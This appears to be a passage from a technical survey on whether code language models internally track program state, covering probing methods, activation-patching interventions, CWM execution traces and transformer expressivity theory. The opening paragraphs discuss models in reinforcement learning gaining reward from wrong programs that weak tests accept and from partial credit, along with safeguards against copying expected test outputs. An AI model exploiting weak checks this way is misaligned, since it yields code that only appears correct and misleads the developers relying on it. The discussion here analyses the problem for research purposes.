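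To improve the tests, Mohsin and colleagues made faulty variants of each repair and rewarded tests that rejected them. The share of accepted repairs that were correct, as judged by the benchmark's own tests, rose to 41.7%. They caution that passing even those tests doesn't prove that a repair behaves correctly in every case.

Other researchers have built safeguards into training. Gehring and colleagues kept the private tests separate so that the model could not copy their expected outputs from the feedback. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* adds an integrity check that can override the verifier.

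Partial credit creates another problem, because it can raise the average reward even if the model doesn't write more correct programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave some credit to programs that compiled but failed verification. The average reward on held-out problems rose quickly from 0.022, but the paper warns that this increase doesn't by itself show that the model got better at writing verified code.

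Weak tests can also distort the pass@k dispute. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues checked some of the written reasoning by hand. For code, they relied on the tests, arguing that a model can hardly pass all of a problem's tests by guessing. But if 2% of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong programs that the tests accept, the model has a 99.4% chance of appearing to solve it within 256 attempts. A model with more varied output is more likely to produce such a program, which would favor the original model at large k.

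## Whether a successful probe shows that the model uses the state

Suppose a linear probe reads 5 from a model's hidden state at the end of a prompt that contains the sum-of-squares function and the call `f(3)`. It is tempting to conclude that the model has worked out the value and will use it to answer. That conclusion rests on three assumptions:

- The hidden state contained the value, and the probe did not compute it.
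- The probe detected the value itself and not some feature of the text that tends to accompany it.
- The model's later layers draw on the same information.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a linear probe can add. Suppose that, on the third pass of the loop, one direction in the hidden state encodes the old value of `s`, which is 1, and another encodes `i * i`, which is 4. Nothing encodes their sum. A linear probe can give each candidate value k the score

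$$2k\,(s + i^2) - k^2,$$

because this is a weighted sum of the two encoded numbers plus a constant for each k. The scores for 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24, so the probe answers 5. The model has supplied the ingredients, and the probe has carried out the last step of the program.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the *control task* as a check on probes. Researchers replace the true labels with random ones, giving all inputs of the same kind the same label. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the label for each kind of input. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

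For example, let the sum-of-squares function start from any value of `s` between 0 and 4, with `n` between 0 and 3. This gives 20 combinations, all with single-digit results. Each combination appears in many programs with different variable names. In the control task, each combination gets a random digit, such as 8 for the combination whose true result is 5, and keeps it in both the training and the test programs. Two probes might then score as follows (the numbers are invented):

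| Probe | True results | Random digits | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 35% | 55 points |
| Two extra layers | 96% | 91% | 5 points |

The larger probe's 96% accuracy is weak evidence about the model, because that probe can learn almost any table of digits. The linear probe's 90% is better evidence but not conclusive, because a probe that did the addition itself would also do well on the true results and badly on random digits. Jin and Rinard's test with alternative meanings for Karel's operations addresses this problem more directly, since the probe has a program to run under either set of meanings.

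Shuffled labels are a weaker check than a control task. When *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* retrained its probes on shuffled labels, their AUC fell to 0.50. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. But shuffling removes any pattern that would carry over to new tasks, so even a very powerful probe would score 0.50. The check can expose leaks between training and test data, but it can't show how much of a probe's original score comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the model's representations.

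A hidden state can also contain information that the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in 2021 that probes can recover sentence properties that a model doesn't need for its task. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to involve the model's own computation.

### Decoding with the model's own layers

Chen and colleagues did this by reading each hidden state in two ways. The first was the linear probe for single-digit answers described at the start of this report. The second, which they call context-stripped decoding, works as follows:

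1. Run the model on a program followed by a comment that begins "The value of result is", and save the hidden state at the last token after a given layer.
2. Run the model on the comment alone, without the program. After the same layer, replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the scores they give to the ten digits.
4. Subtract the scores that the model gives for the comment alone, with no replacement. This corrects for a strong preference for the digit 1 that the comment itself creates.

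If the true answer then has the highest score, the remaining layers can turn that hidden state into the answer without seeing the program.

Chen and colleagues call an answer "available" from the first layer at which the probe gets it right, and "ready" from the first layer at which both methods do. They call the interval in between "brewing". In their main model, the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, brewing lasted 10.7 layers on average, or 38% of the model's depth. Across the sixteen models, the average ranged from 24% to 42% of the model's depth. A probe can therefore often read an answer from hidden states that the model's own layers can't yet decode.

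The size of the gap is less certain. It can't be negative, because an answer counts as ready only if the probe is also right. Yet the probe was right as early as the model's own layers in only 74.2% of programs. The probe may also have been right by luck at some early layers. Averaged over all models, answers to the loop programs became available at 12% of depth, which would be the third or fourth layer of the main model and seems very early to have finished a loop. When Chen and colleagues required three correct layers in a row, the gap was still about 10 layers, but neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so a lucky guess can carry over from one layer to the next. They report no control task for their probes.

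They checked the second method with a variant that kept the original prompt and blocked the comment's access to the program after each layer, instead of moving the hidden state to a new prompt. Accuracy rose with depth in almost the same way (correlation 0.978). But both versions cut the model off from the program, so a failure may mean only that the model still had to look something up there, as Wu and colleagues' model did when it followed a chain of variables.

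### Four outcomes

Chen and colleagues sorted the programs by what happened to the right answer:

- *Resolved*: the answer became ready, and the model gave it.
- *Overprocessed*: the answer became ready, but the model gave a different one.
- *Misresolved*: the answer never became ready, and the model's last layers settled on a wrong digit.
- *Unresolved*: the answer never became ready, and the last layers didn't settle on any digit.

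They left out programs for which the probe was wrong at every layer, at most 5.9% of any family. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Program family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking (pass a value along unchanged) | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Computing (several steps of arithmetic) | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Conditional (choose a branch) | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
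| Function call (change a value in nested functions) | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Loop (update one or two variables repeatedly) | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Unrolled loop (the same updates on separate lines) | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |

The model did best on value tracking, where the answer is already in the text and needs no calculation.

The type of failure depended on what made the programs harder. When arithmetic programs went from two steps to four, the resolved share fell from 42.6% to 12.6% and the overprocessed share rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When function calls went from one level of nesting to three, the resolved share fell from 61.1% to 2.5% and the unresolved share rose from 19.1% to 57.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper calls mainly stop the answer from becoming ready.

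Their figures also show that, at three levels, the answer became ready in about 40% of programs but the model gave it in only 2.5%. That is about one ready answer in sixteen, a lower rate than picking a digit at random would achieve. In many of these programs, the model may never have held the answer, and the two methods may have hit on the right digit by chance at one of 28 layers.

The subtraction in step 4 also affects what counts as ready. After the last layer, only the conversion to token scores remains, so the transplanted hidden state must reproduce the model's original scores. Yet for programs that the model answered correctly but whose answer never became ready, decoding from the last layer gave the right digit only 28.4% of the time. The mismatch must come from the subtraction or from the way the method scores answers that are not digits. Without the subtraction, answers still became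 available before they became ready in all sixteen models, but the shares of the four outcomes changed.

### What the interventions changed

Chen and colleagues then intervened in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to test whether these hidden states affect its answers.

They first moved hidden states into a neutral prompt for the value of `x` and let the model produce any token. Hidden states from two to eight layers before the answer was ready gave the right answer 3% to 18% of the time, depending on the program family. At the layer where the answer became ready, the rate was 20% to 44%. The average increase was 21.2 percentage points, though it was only 9.8 for loops.

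For overprocessed programs, the researchers took the hidden state from the layer where the answer became ready and mixed it into the hidden state two layers later, at a weight of 30%. This corrected 47.8% of the wrong answers on average, ranging from 36.7% for function calls to 67.3% for value tracking. But when they did the same to arithmetic programs that the model had answered correctly, only 60% of the answers stayed correct.

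For unresolved programs, they mixed the first hidden state from which the probe had read the answer into one of the last layers. This corrected 22% to 38% of the wrong answers, and 84% to 100% of the answers that were already right stayed right. Both mixing experiments used 50 failures and 25 successes per family.

These results are stronger evidence than a probe score, because changing the hidden state changed the model's output. But the researchers used the true answer to choose which hidden state to restore. If both methods produced the right digit by chance at some layer, restoring that layer's hidden state could still push the output toward the right digit. A fairer test would also restore hidden states from layers where both methods agreed on a wrong digit, and check whether the output moved toward that digit just as often.

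### Loops and unrolled loops

Each loop program had an unrolled twin with the same starting values, updates and result. In one pair, both programs start with `a` at 3 and `b` at 4, run `a, b = b, a + 1` four times and return 5. The loop version uses a `for` statement, and the unrolled version has the line written out four times. Answers became available at similar layers in both forms but became ready less often in the unrolled form.

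To find the cause, Chen and colleagues examined 107 pairs that update two variables. Starting at layer 22, the model favored the right answer more strongly in the loop run than in the unrolled run. Most of this advantage came from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that transform each token's vector separately. Copying the MLP outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the unrolled run closed 82.6% of the gap in the right answer's score, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers.

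Copying from layer 26 alone closed 59.8% of the gap and corrected one answer. Copying from an unrelated program at the same layer closed 29.5% and corrected none, so about half of the single-layer effect did not depend on the matching program. The experiment shows where the model strengthens its answer, but not where, or whether, the model updates `a` and `b`.

### Coder models, base models and the study's limits

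Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Coder with the general Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The coder models generally resolved more programs, with the largest gains on loops and function calls and smaller gains on value tracking and conditionals. One would expect this pattern if code text teaches a model to compute values and not just to copy them. Overprocessed and unresolved programs remained common. On a sample of 200 *CRUXEval* programs, the 1.5-billion-parameter coder model scored 40.0% and its general counterpart 33.5%. At 7 billion parameters the scores were 50.5% and 49.0%, a difference of three programs.

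All these results come from short programs with single-digit answers. A pilot with 200 two-digit answers found a similar gap, but it was too small to extend the main figures. The probes also tested only for the final answer, which is a more basic limit on what they show about program state. Finding that a model resolves `f(3)` to 5 doesn't show that it went through the values 0, 0 and 1 first.

### Signals that code is correct

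The two readings can also help predict whether an answer is right without knowing the right answer. Chen and colleagues combined the two methods' certainty and agreement over the last quarter of the layers into one score, which distinguished resolved programs from the rest with an AUC of 0.850. Other researchers look for a similar signal when models write or judge code.

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters pairs of solutions to the same task, one correct and one incorrect. They subtracted one solution's hidden state from the other's and found the direction along which these differences varied most. They scored new programs by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. This method picked the one correct solution out of four on 50% to 56% of tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark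 whose tasks use external software libraries. Random choice scored 27.5%, and picking the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability scored 5% to 6%.

A score so far below chance points to a flaw in the comparison. The correct solution was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three incorrect ones came from language models. The models evidently assigned higher probability to generated code, even when it was wrong. A direction that only separated reference solutions from generated code would also have scored well.

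The second test is less open to this objection because it ranks several programs sampled from a model. On HumanEval, choosing the program with the best score raised the success rate by 21.3% relative to a single attempt, compared with 17.7% for an existing system trained to rank programs. On BigCodeBench the gain was 51.1%, but random selection already gave 32.5%.

In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) removed the differences in style by making each incorrect program from a correct one with a single fault added, such as a plus changed to a minus or a deleted statement. On BigCodeBench, a direction found from such pairs distinguished the correct program from the incorrect one in 83.3% of new pairs. When the direction was used to pick the correct solution out of four independent ones, it was right 19.6% of the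 time, below the 25% expected by chance. Directions found from the original kind of pairs averaged 56.7% on the same task. On HumanEval the difference was much smaller, 47.6% against 52.8%.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that spotting a fault in a copy differs from judging an independent solution. If the direction reflected what code does when it runs, we would expect it to work for both. Some artificial faults may also look odd as text, so a model could notice them without following the program.

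*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a correctness signal need not involve program state. Di Cicco gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 444 LiveCodeBench problems and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. A linear probe predicted whether the first attempt would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. To remove the influence of length, Di Cicco used a linear fit to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what was left. The AUC was still 0.842.

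Prompt length therefore explains little of the result. But the hidden state can't contain the values of variables in a program that doesn't exist yet. More likely, the probe detects how hard the problem is for the model. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco controlled only for length.

Difficulty could also explain part of the results for coding agents. *Latent Programming Horizons* covers 22,714 runs in which two models worked on real software projects. Probes predicted, with an AUC of up to 0.83, whether the current code would pass the benchmark's tests. They also predicted the outcome up to about 25 steps ahead, which the paper takes as a sign that agents anticipate their future edits.

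However, the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the code often stays the same for 25 steps. A task's difficulty also stays the same throughout a run. This would explain why, for one model, the AUC leveled off at about 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.60 on the other, even 50 steps ahead. Agents also read test results as they work, and a probe may detect those results in the text. The paper acknowledges that its probes don't show that the agents use the information.

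### Why expecting failure is different from knowing the state

Suppose a model writes the sum-of-squares function with `range(n + 1)` in place of `range(n)`. If it tracks program state, it can compute that `f(3)` returns 14. Detecting the mistake also requires interpreting the task correctly, so that the expected result is 5. A model that interpreted the task as including `n` could track every variable correctly and still classify the program as correct.

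Conversely, a model may associate difficult tasks, unfamiliar libraries or untidy code with failure, and usually be right, without working out any values. A correctness signal is one number for a whole program, so it can't distinguish a program that returns 14 from one that returns 6. It can help developers decide which programs to check first, but it is poor evidence that a model tracks state.

### From weaker to stronger evidence

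The kinds of evidence about program state can be ranked by how much they support, starting with the weakest:

1. *A probe predicts whether code is correct.* Something in the hidden state goes along with success. It may be the difficulty of the task or the style of the code.
2. *A probe predicts a variable's value better than chance.* The hidden state contains something related to the value, possibly just the numbers visible in the prompt.
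3. *The probe also beats simple baselines and has high selectivity.* Memorization and the surface features tested don't explain the result. The probe may still do part of the calculation.
4. *The probe does worse when researchers change what the operations mean.* The hidden state probably reflects the program's real meaning and not only its text, provided that both versions are equally hard to compute.
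5. *The model's own layers can decode the value from a transplanted hidden state.* The value is in a form that the model can use. In a normal run it may not do so.
6. *Changing a hidden state during a run changes the answer as predicted.* The answer depends on what that hidden state contains. The best version of this test moves the answer to a new value chosen in advance, as Wu and colleagues did with copied digits, because restoring a right answer can favor lucky matches.
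7. *Changing an intermediate value changes everything computed from it.* If researchers changed `s` from 1 to 2 after the second pass of the loop, the model should answer 6 instead of 5. Consistent results of this kind across many programs would show that a model calculates with program state. None of the experiments described in this section tested this.

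## Whether models hold the state internally or depend on writing it out

A model that prints every state needs to compute only one step at a time, so even a perfect trace of `f(3)` doesn't show that it could carry `s` through the loop in its hidden states alone. Researchers can test this by withholding the written states, training models to skip them, or checking when each value appears in the hidden states as a model writes.

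### CWM without the intermediate states

Meta's team compared four ways of answering the same *CRUXEval* questions. CWM wrote a full trace, or it had to give the returned value immediately after the call. It also answered in ordinary language, with and without written reasoning. *CWM* gives these accuracies:

| How the model answered | Average length | Before reinforcement learning | Finished model |
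|---|---|---|---|
| Trace format, result only | | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary language, result only | | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Full trace | 497 tokens | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Written reasoning | 1,164 tokens | 83.3% | 94.3% |

The finished CWM model was almost 30 points more accurate when it wrote out the states than when it gave only the result in the same format. The weights were identical, so CWM depends on the written states for many of these programs, even though the programs are short. Written reasoning was more accurate still, but it took more than twice as many tokens. It was also the only method that clearly improved during reinforcement learning.

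The gap was even wider when the team asked whether a program would ever stop. CWM got 37% right when it answered directly and 94% when it reasoned first. Always answering that the program stops would have scored 50%. To get credit for saying that a program runs forever, the model also had to name an input on which it never stops.

### Training a model to jump

CWM may have done badly at giving results directly because it had little training in doing so. Beck and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CWM to predict the state after a debugger command. When the command was to jump to the end of the function, their model got 77.9% of *CRUXEval* outputs right, compared with 58.1% for the original CWM. When the command was a breakpoint at the line that returns the result, it got 83.2%. That is less than five points below CWM's score with full traces, even though the model wrote out none of the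 intermediate states.

Much of CWM's difficulty therefore came from its training, not from a fixed limit on what it can compute internally. The breakpoint score somewhat overstates its ability, because the command specifies which `return` line the program will reach. A much smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored 57.7% with the same command after training from scratch on 150 billion tokens of debugger data.

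Beck and colleagues put a varying number of single steps before the final jump, so that the jump skipped between none and all of the run. Accuracy fell as the skipped share grew, and faster for the small model. Most errors were in the values of variables and results, while the models usually predicted the next line and type of event correctly. These scores measure only outputs, so they don't show whether the models went through the skipped states internally or found the result some other way.

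### What a single pass can compute

In theory, it should be hard for a model to predict a program's state many steps ahead without writing out the states in between. One reason is that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it must produce a token. A longer program adds tokens that the model can process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

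Researchers study this limit with *permutations*, which are reorderings of a set of objects. In code, a permutation of five variables looks like this:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d
```

Python reads all the old values before it assigns the new ones, so `a` gets the old value of `c`, `b` gets the old value of `e`, and so on. The task is to work out which value each variable holds after a list of such commands. It needs no arithmetic, but Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that many other tracking tasks can be turned into this one if there are at least five objects, as Barrington proved in 1986.

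According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written steps in a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, using gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Tracking three shuffled objects is in TC⁰, but tracking five is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits get deeper as the input gets longer. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer can track five variables through programs of every length in a single pass.

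Written steps remove this limit, provided there are enough of them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, they are enough for tasks such as permutation tracking, a result that *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also reaches. For programs in general, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) quotes bounds from earlier work:

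$$\mathrm{TIME}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(r^2 + n^2).$$

Here n is the length of the input, TIME(r) contains the problems that a simple computer can solve in about r steps, and CoT(r) contains those that a transformer can solve with about r written tokens. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A transformer can match r steps of computation with about r tokens, and r tokens can't replace more than about r² + n² steps. In the proofs, the transformer typically stores the machine's state in the tokens it generates, much as CWM stores variables in its trace.

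These theorems show what a model could do with suitable weights, not whether training will produce those weights. We can also infer little from them about short programs. A model that combined neighboring commands in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, could reduce 128 permutations to one in seven rounds, and CWM has 64 layers.

### How trained transformers track permutations

Li and colleagues found that transformers learn to combine commands in this way. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on a million sequences, each with 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models had to predict the order of the objects after every permutation without receiving the earlier orders as input, so they had to track the order internally.

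They considered several methods a model might use and worked out what probes and interventions should find for each. A model that simulated the sequence step by step would compute one more state per layer, so the share of states a probe could read would rise in a straight line with depth. In fact, it rose roughly exponentially. When they transplanted hidden states, the deeper layers also depended on ever fewer of the earlier tokens. Both results fit a method that groups the permutations, so that

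$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3).$$

Each additional layer doubles the length of the stretch a hidden state summarizes. Some models used a variant that first determines whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, though they caution that their tests can rule out a method but can't prove that a model uses one.

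This affects how researchers should look for program state. In the formula above, the model gets the state after the fourth permutation from (a₀a₁) and (a₂a₃) and never uses the state after the third. If researchers changed its hidden representation of that state, the final answer would stay the same, even though the model tracks the objects correctly. If changing an intermediate value changes the answer as predicted, that is therefore good evidence that the model tracks state, but it may still track state if the answer doesn't change.

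Both methods worked almost perfectly on sequences up to about the training length, then failed abruptly on longer ones. The models could therefore track state without writing it out, but only at lengths that training had covered.

Training also has to supply enough information about the state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* presents permutations of five variables as Python sessions in which print statements reveal part of the state. A small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands quickly lost accuracy as the prints became less frequent. When each command reshuffled all five variables, it failed once some commands had no print after them. Li and colleagues' models probably succeeded because they had a correct answer to learn from after every permutation.

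DeltaNet, the recurrent network in the same study, coped with infrequent prints and with sessions longer than those in its training. At each token, it multiplies its memory by a matrix I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1. For two stored values, β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2 give

$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps them. A version of DeltaNet that limited β to at most 1 can't make this swap, and it failed, as did a transformer of the same size. In the successful network, a single component consistently set β close to 2. Limiting β in that component sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other component in its layer had no effect. This network holds the state between prints and uses it.

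### Values that appear as the model writes

The permutation models trained specifically on tracking. To see what general language models do when they are free to write, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used short arithmetic problems such as this one:

```
A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?
```

After three worked examples, the model writes out the solution, including the equations `B = 5` and `A = 1 + 5`, and ends with `A = 6`. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position to find out when the values of `A` and `B` become readable.

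They had published an opposite conclusion about `B` in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024). The table compares the best probe accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B in the April 2025 revision of that paper and in the 2026 version:

| Value | Steps needed | Before writing, 2025 | Before writing, 2026 | During writing, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `B` | 1 | 99.7% | 50.5% | 100% |
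| `A` | 2 | 54.7% | 17.9% | 100% |

In 2025, the model seemed to have worked out `B` before it wrote anything. In the 2026 version, no expression in the probes' training problems, such as 2 + 3, appeared in the test problems. With single-digit numbers and results, only 110 sums and differences are possible, so 10,000 training problems would contain each one about 90 times. The earlier probes could simply have learned that 2 + 3 goes with 5. This separation of training and test expressions very likely explains most of the drop, and it shows that a probe can easily make a model seem to compute ahead.

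In the later experiment, probes could not read a value reliably until a few tokens before the model wrote it down. This held for all nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested. Before the models started writing, probe accuracy for `B` ranged from 29% to 67%, so the hidden states contained some information about its value but apparently not a finished result.

Interventions on Qwen2.5-7B support this. Kudo and colleagues replaced some of the model's hidden states with those from a problem with different numbers. Replacing the states at the written steps changed the final answer, but replacing the states at the original problem hardly ever did. Replacing the states at `B = 2 + 3` in the problem also had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote for `B`. Each value the model wrote depended mainly on the most recent equation that contained the necessary numbers.

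The worked examples established that the model would write out every step, so it did not need to compute anything early. When Chen and colleagues made a related model answer immediately, they used probes to detect many results in its hidden states by the end of the prompt. Models may therefore be able to hold more state internally than they do when they can write it down.

### Where written traces still go wrong

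Even with a full trace, the model has to work out internally what each line does. Rahmani examined where CWM fails at this. Of its 114 wrong answers on *CRUXEval*, 73% were strings, although they made up only 46% of the correct outputs. Dictionaries made up 8% of the correct outputs and none of the wrong answers.

To separate the type of data from the structure of the program, Rahmani had CWM trace programs that apply several simple functions one after another. With five functions in a row, it made no mistakes on numbers, lists, sets and other types apart from strings, though there were only ten programs for each of seven types. For strings, Rahmani kept the 15 functions that CWM handled best individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The last column shows what to expect if each function in a chain went wrong independently at that average rate:

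| String functions in a row | Measured accuracy | Expected from single functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

Rahmani attributes the difference to tokenization. The text `-.` is one token on its own, but the tokenizer splits `a-.-.b` into `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, so the token for `-.` never appears. When asked to split this string at each `-.`, CWM returned `a`, `-` and `b` instead of `a`, an empty string and `b`. After one function changes a string, the model may have to apply the next function to a completely different sequence of tokens.

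The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The string functions often change every character, whereas a typical list function adds or removes one element. Longer values and more work per line could also have lowered accuracy.

Writing out more of the intermediate steps in a program helped CWM somewhat. Rahmani took the programs that CWM had got wrong and split their nested expressions into separate lines, for example by storing `nums.count(n)` in a variable before using it. This raised the *CRUXEval* score from 85.0% to 90.4%. The score could not have fallen, because Rahmani changed only programs that CWM had got wrong, but the result fits the view that some errors come from asking the model to do too much between one written state and the next.

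### Losing the place in a long program

Rahmani also tested CWM on programs of 8 to 128 permutations of five variables. CWM wrote all five values after every command, yet its accuracy collapsed on programs with more than 64 commands. An illustration with three variables shows how an error enters:

| Command | `a` | `b` | `c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| `a, b, c = b, c, a` (correct) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
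| `a, b, c = b, a, c` (next line of the program) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| `a, b, c = c, a, b` (what CWM wrote instead) | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The last row correctly updates the values for the command that CWM wrote, but that command isn't the next line of the program. Every later state then starts from the wrong values.

Rahmani therefore supplied the correct command at each step and had CWM predict only the values. CWM then got the final state right in 90% of the 128-command programs. If errors were independent and never canceled out, that would mean about one wrong update in 1,200. Rahmani concludes that a transformer can carry state reliably over long runs when it gets the correct commands and writes the full state after each one.

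However, supplying the commands also gives the model its position in the code, which is part of the program state. CWM's frames contain the text of each executed line but no line number. Five variables allow only 120 permutations, so a program with 128 of them must repeat some. When a line occurs twice, the model can't tell from its text alone which line comes next and has to work out its position from the rest of the trace. Repeated lines may explain some of the wrong commands, although Rahmani didn't test this. If the more ordinary programs that Beck and colleagues used had fewer repeated lines, that could also explain why they found that models predicted the next line better than the values.

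### Whether the written state counts

Someone who favors trace training can reply that this is the wrong standard, because the definition of a code world model doesn't require the current state to be in the hidden states. A Python interpreter keeps variables in memory and looks them up when it needs them. The theoretical results support this reply, since transformers that write out steps gain their extra power by using the text as memory. Kudo and colleagues' interventions show a model relying on what it has written.

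The reply is convincing if the question is whether CWM, together with its trace, can simulate Python. The model and the text then form one system, and it is fair to judge them together. But that system has only the information that the text records or the model can reconstruct from it. CWM's format leaves out the position in a long list of similar commands. It also leaves out whether two names refer to the same list. After `p = q`, adding an element to `p` also changes `q`, but a frame that shows two equal lists looks the same whether they are one object or two. Writing out the state also uses many tokens. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 4.1% of CWM's traces for HumanEval programs reached the limit before they finished.

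The reply is weaker if trace training is supposed to help a model write code directly. A model that writes `range(n)` in one go has no trace to consult, so any knowledge of what `s` will hold has to come from its hidden states. A model that reasons first can write out states before it commits to a program. Meta's team shows CWM doing something similar on a contest problem. It drafts a solution, makes up test inputs and compares its predicted outputs with the results of running the code.

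## Whether training on traces helps models write code

In trace training, a model learns to predict what a given program does. Writing code is the reverse problem: the model is given the desired result and has to find a program that produces it. If trace training teaches a model how programs execute in general, it should also help the model write code and find the faulty line when a program fails a test. Researchers call improvement on a task that a model did not train on *transfer*.

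Traces could also help more directly, if the model writes one out before it writes the code. *CWM* shows examples in which the model receives only a description of a function, or a test such as `assert f(3) == 5`. The model writes a plausible trace of the missing function, then assembles the function's body from the lines in the trace. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

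### Meta's comparison at 8 billion parameters

Meta's team ran an *ablation*, comparing models trained with and without particular kinds of data to find out what each contributed. They pre-trained a model of 8 billion parameters, a quarter of CWM's size, on 6 trillion tokens, then continued with 1 trillion tokens of mid-training on four different mixtures. The mixtures differed in their use of pull requests (proposed changes to real projects on GitHub), Python traces and agent trajectories.

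| Data included in mid-training | *CRUXEval* outputs | *CRUXEval* inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and Python traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, Python traces and agent trajectories | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

The SWE-bench scores come from after a round of fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, and the *CRUXEval* scores from before it.

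Training on Python traces raised output prediction scores by 29.3 points. It also raised scores on input prediction, in which the model has to find an input that leads to a given output, by 5.7 points. The traces run only forwards, from input to output, so this second gain shows limited transfer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, the model solved one fewer problem with trace training than without it.

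With 500 problems, two equally good models can easily differ by two or three points, so the comparison can't rule out a small benefit. But the team also measured how well each model predicted the text of correct repairs, which depends less on chance. Training on pull requests lowered the average error from 0.64 to 0.55, and adding traces lowered it only to 0.54.

Adding agent trajectories raised the 8-billion-parameter model's SWE-bench score by 3.7 points. The trajectories record both a computer's replies to commands and how larger models went about repairing software, so the smaller model may have gained by imitating the larger ones. Meta's team didn't train a version on the actions alone or the replies alone. They also didn't add trajectories without traces, so the gain might depend on having both.

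*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives some evidence that models benefit from imitating agents' actions. Mid-training on a data mixture that included agent trajectories raised one model's score on the difficult DeepSWE benchmark from 11.7 to 15.7, while ordinary software-engineering data alone helped much less. The training used "tool-response masking", which usually means that the computer's replies don't count towards the training error. If so, the model improved without having to learn to predict those replies.

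Meta's ablation did not test writing a function from a description. The finished CWM can be compared only roughly with Qwen3 32B, because the two models differ in far more than training on traces. With its reasoning mode off, CWM led Qwen3 32B by 10.9 points at predicting outputs on CRUXEval and by 2.9 points on HumanEval+, but trailed it by 4.8 points on MBPP. CWM's large lead in predicting execution did not come with an equally large lead in writing code.

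### CodeAlchemy with and without traces

Gupta and colleagues did test how well models write functions. They took a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 trillion tokens and trained two versions of it on 100 billion more. A tenth of the data for one version came from their CodeTrace corpus, which was replaced with different data for the other.

| Test | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
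| TraceEval (overlap with the true trace) | 12.1% | 0.75% |
| *CRUXEval* outputs | 40.8% | 38.5% |
| *CRUXEval* inputs | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| HumanEval | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| MBPP | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Exercises in C++ | 40.9% | 37.6% |
| Exercises in Go | 53.6% | 17.8% |
| Exercises in Java | 32.6% | 21.6% |

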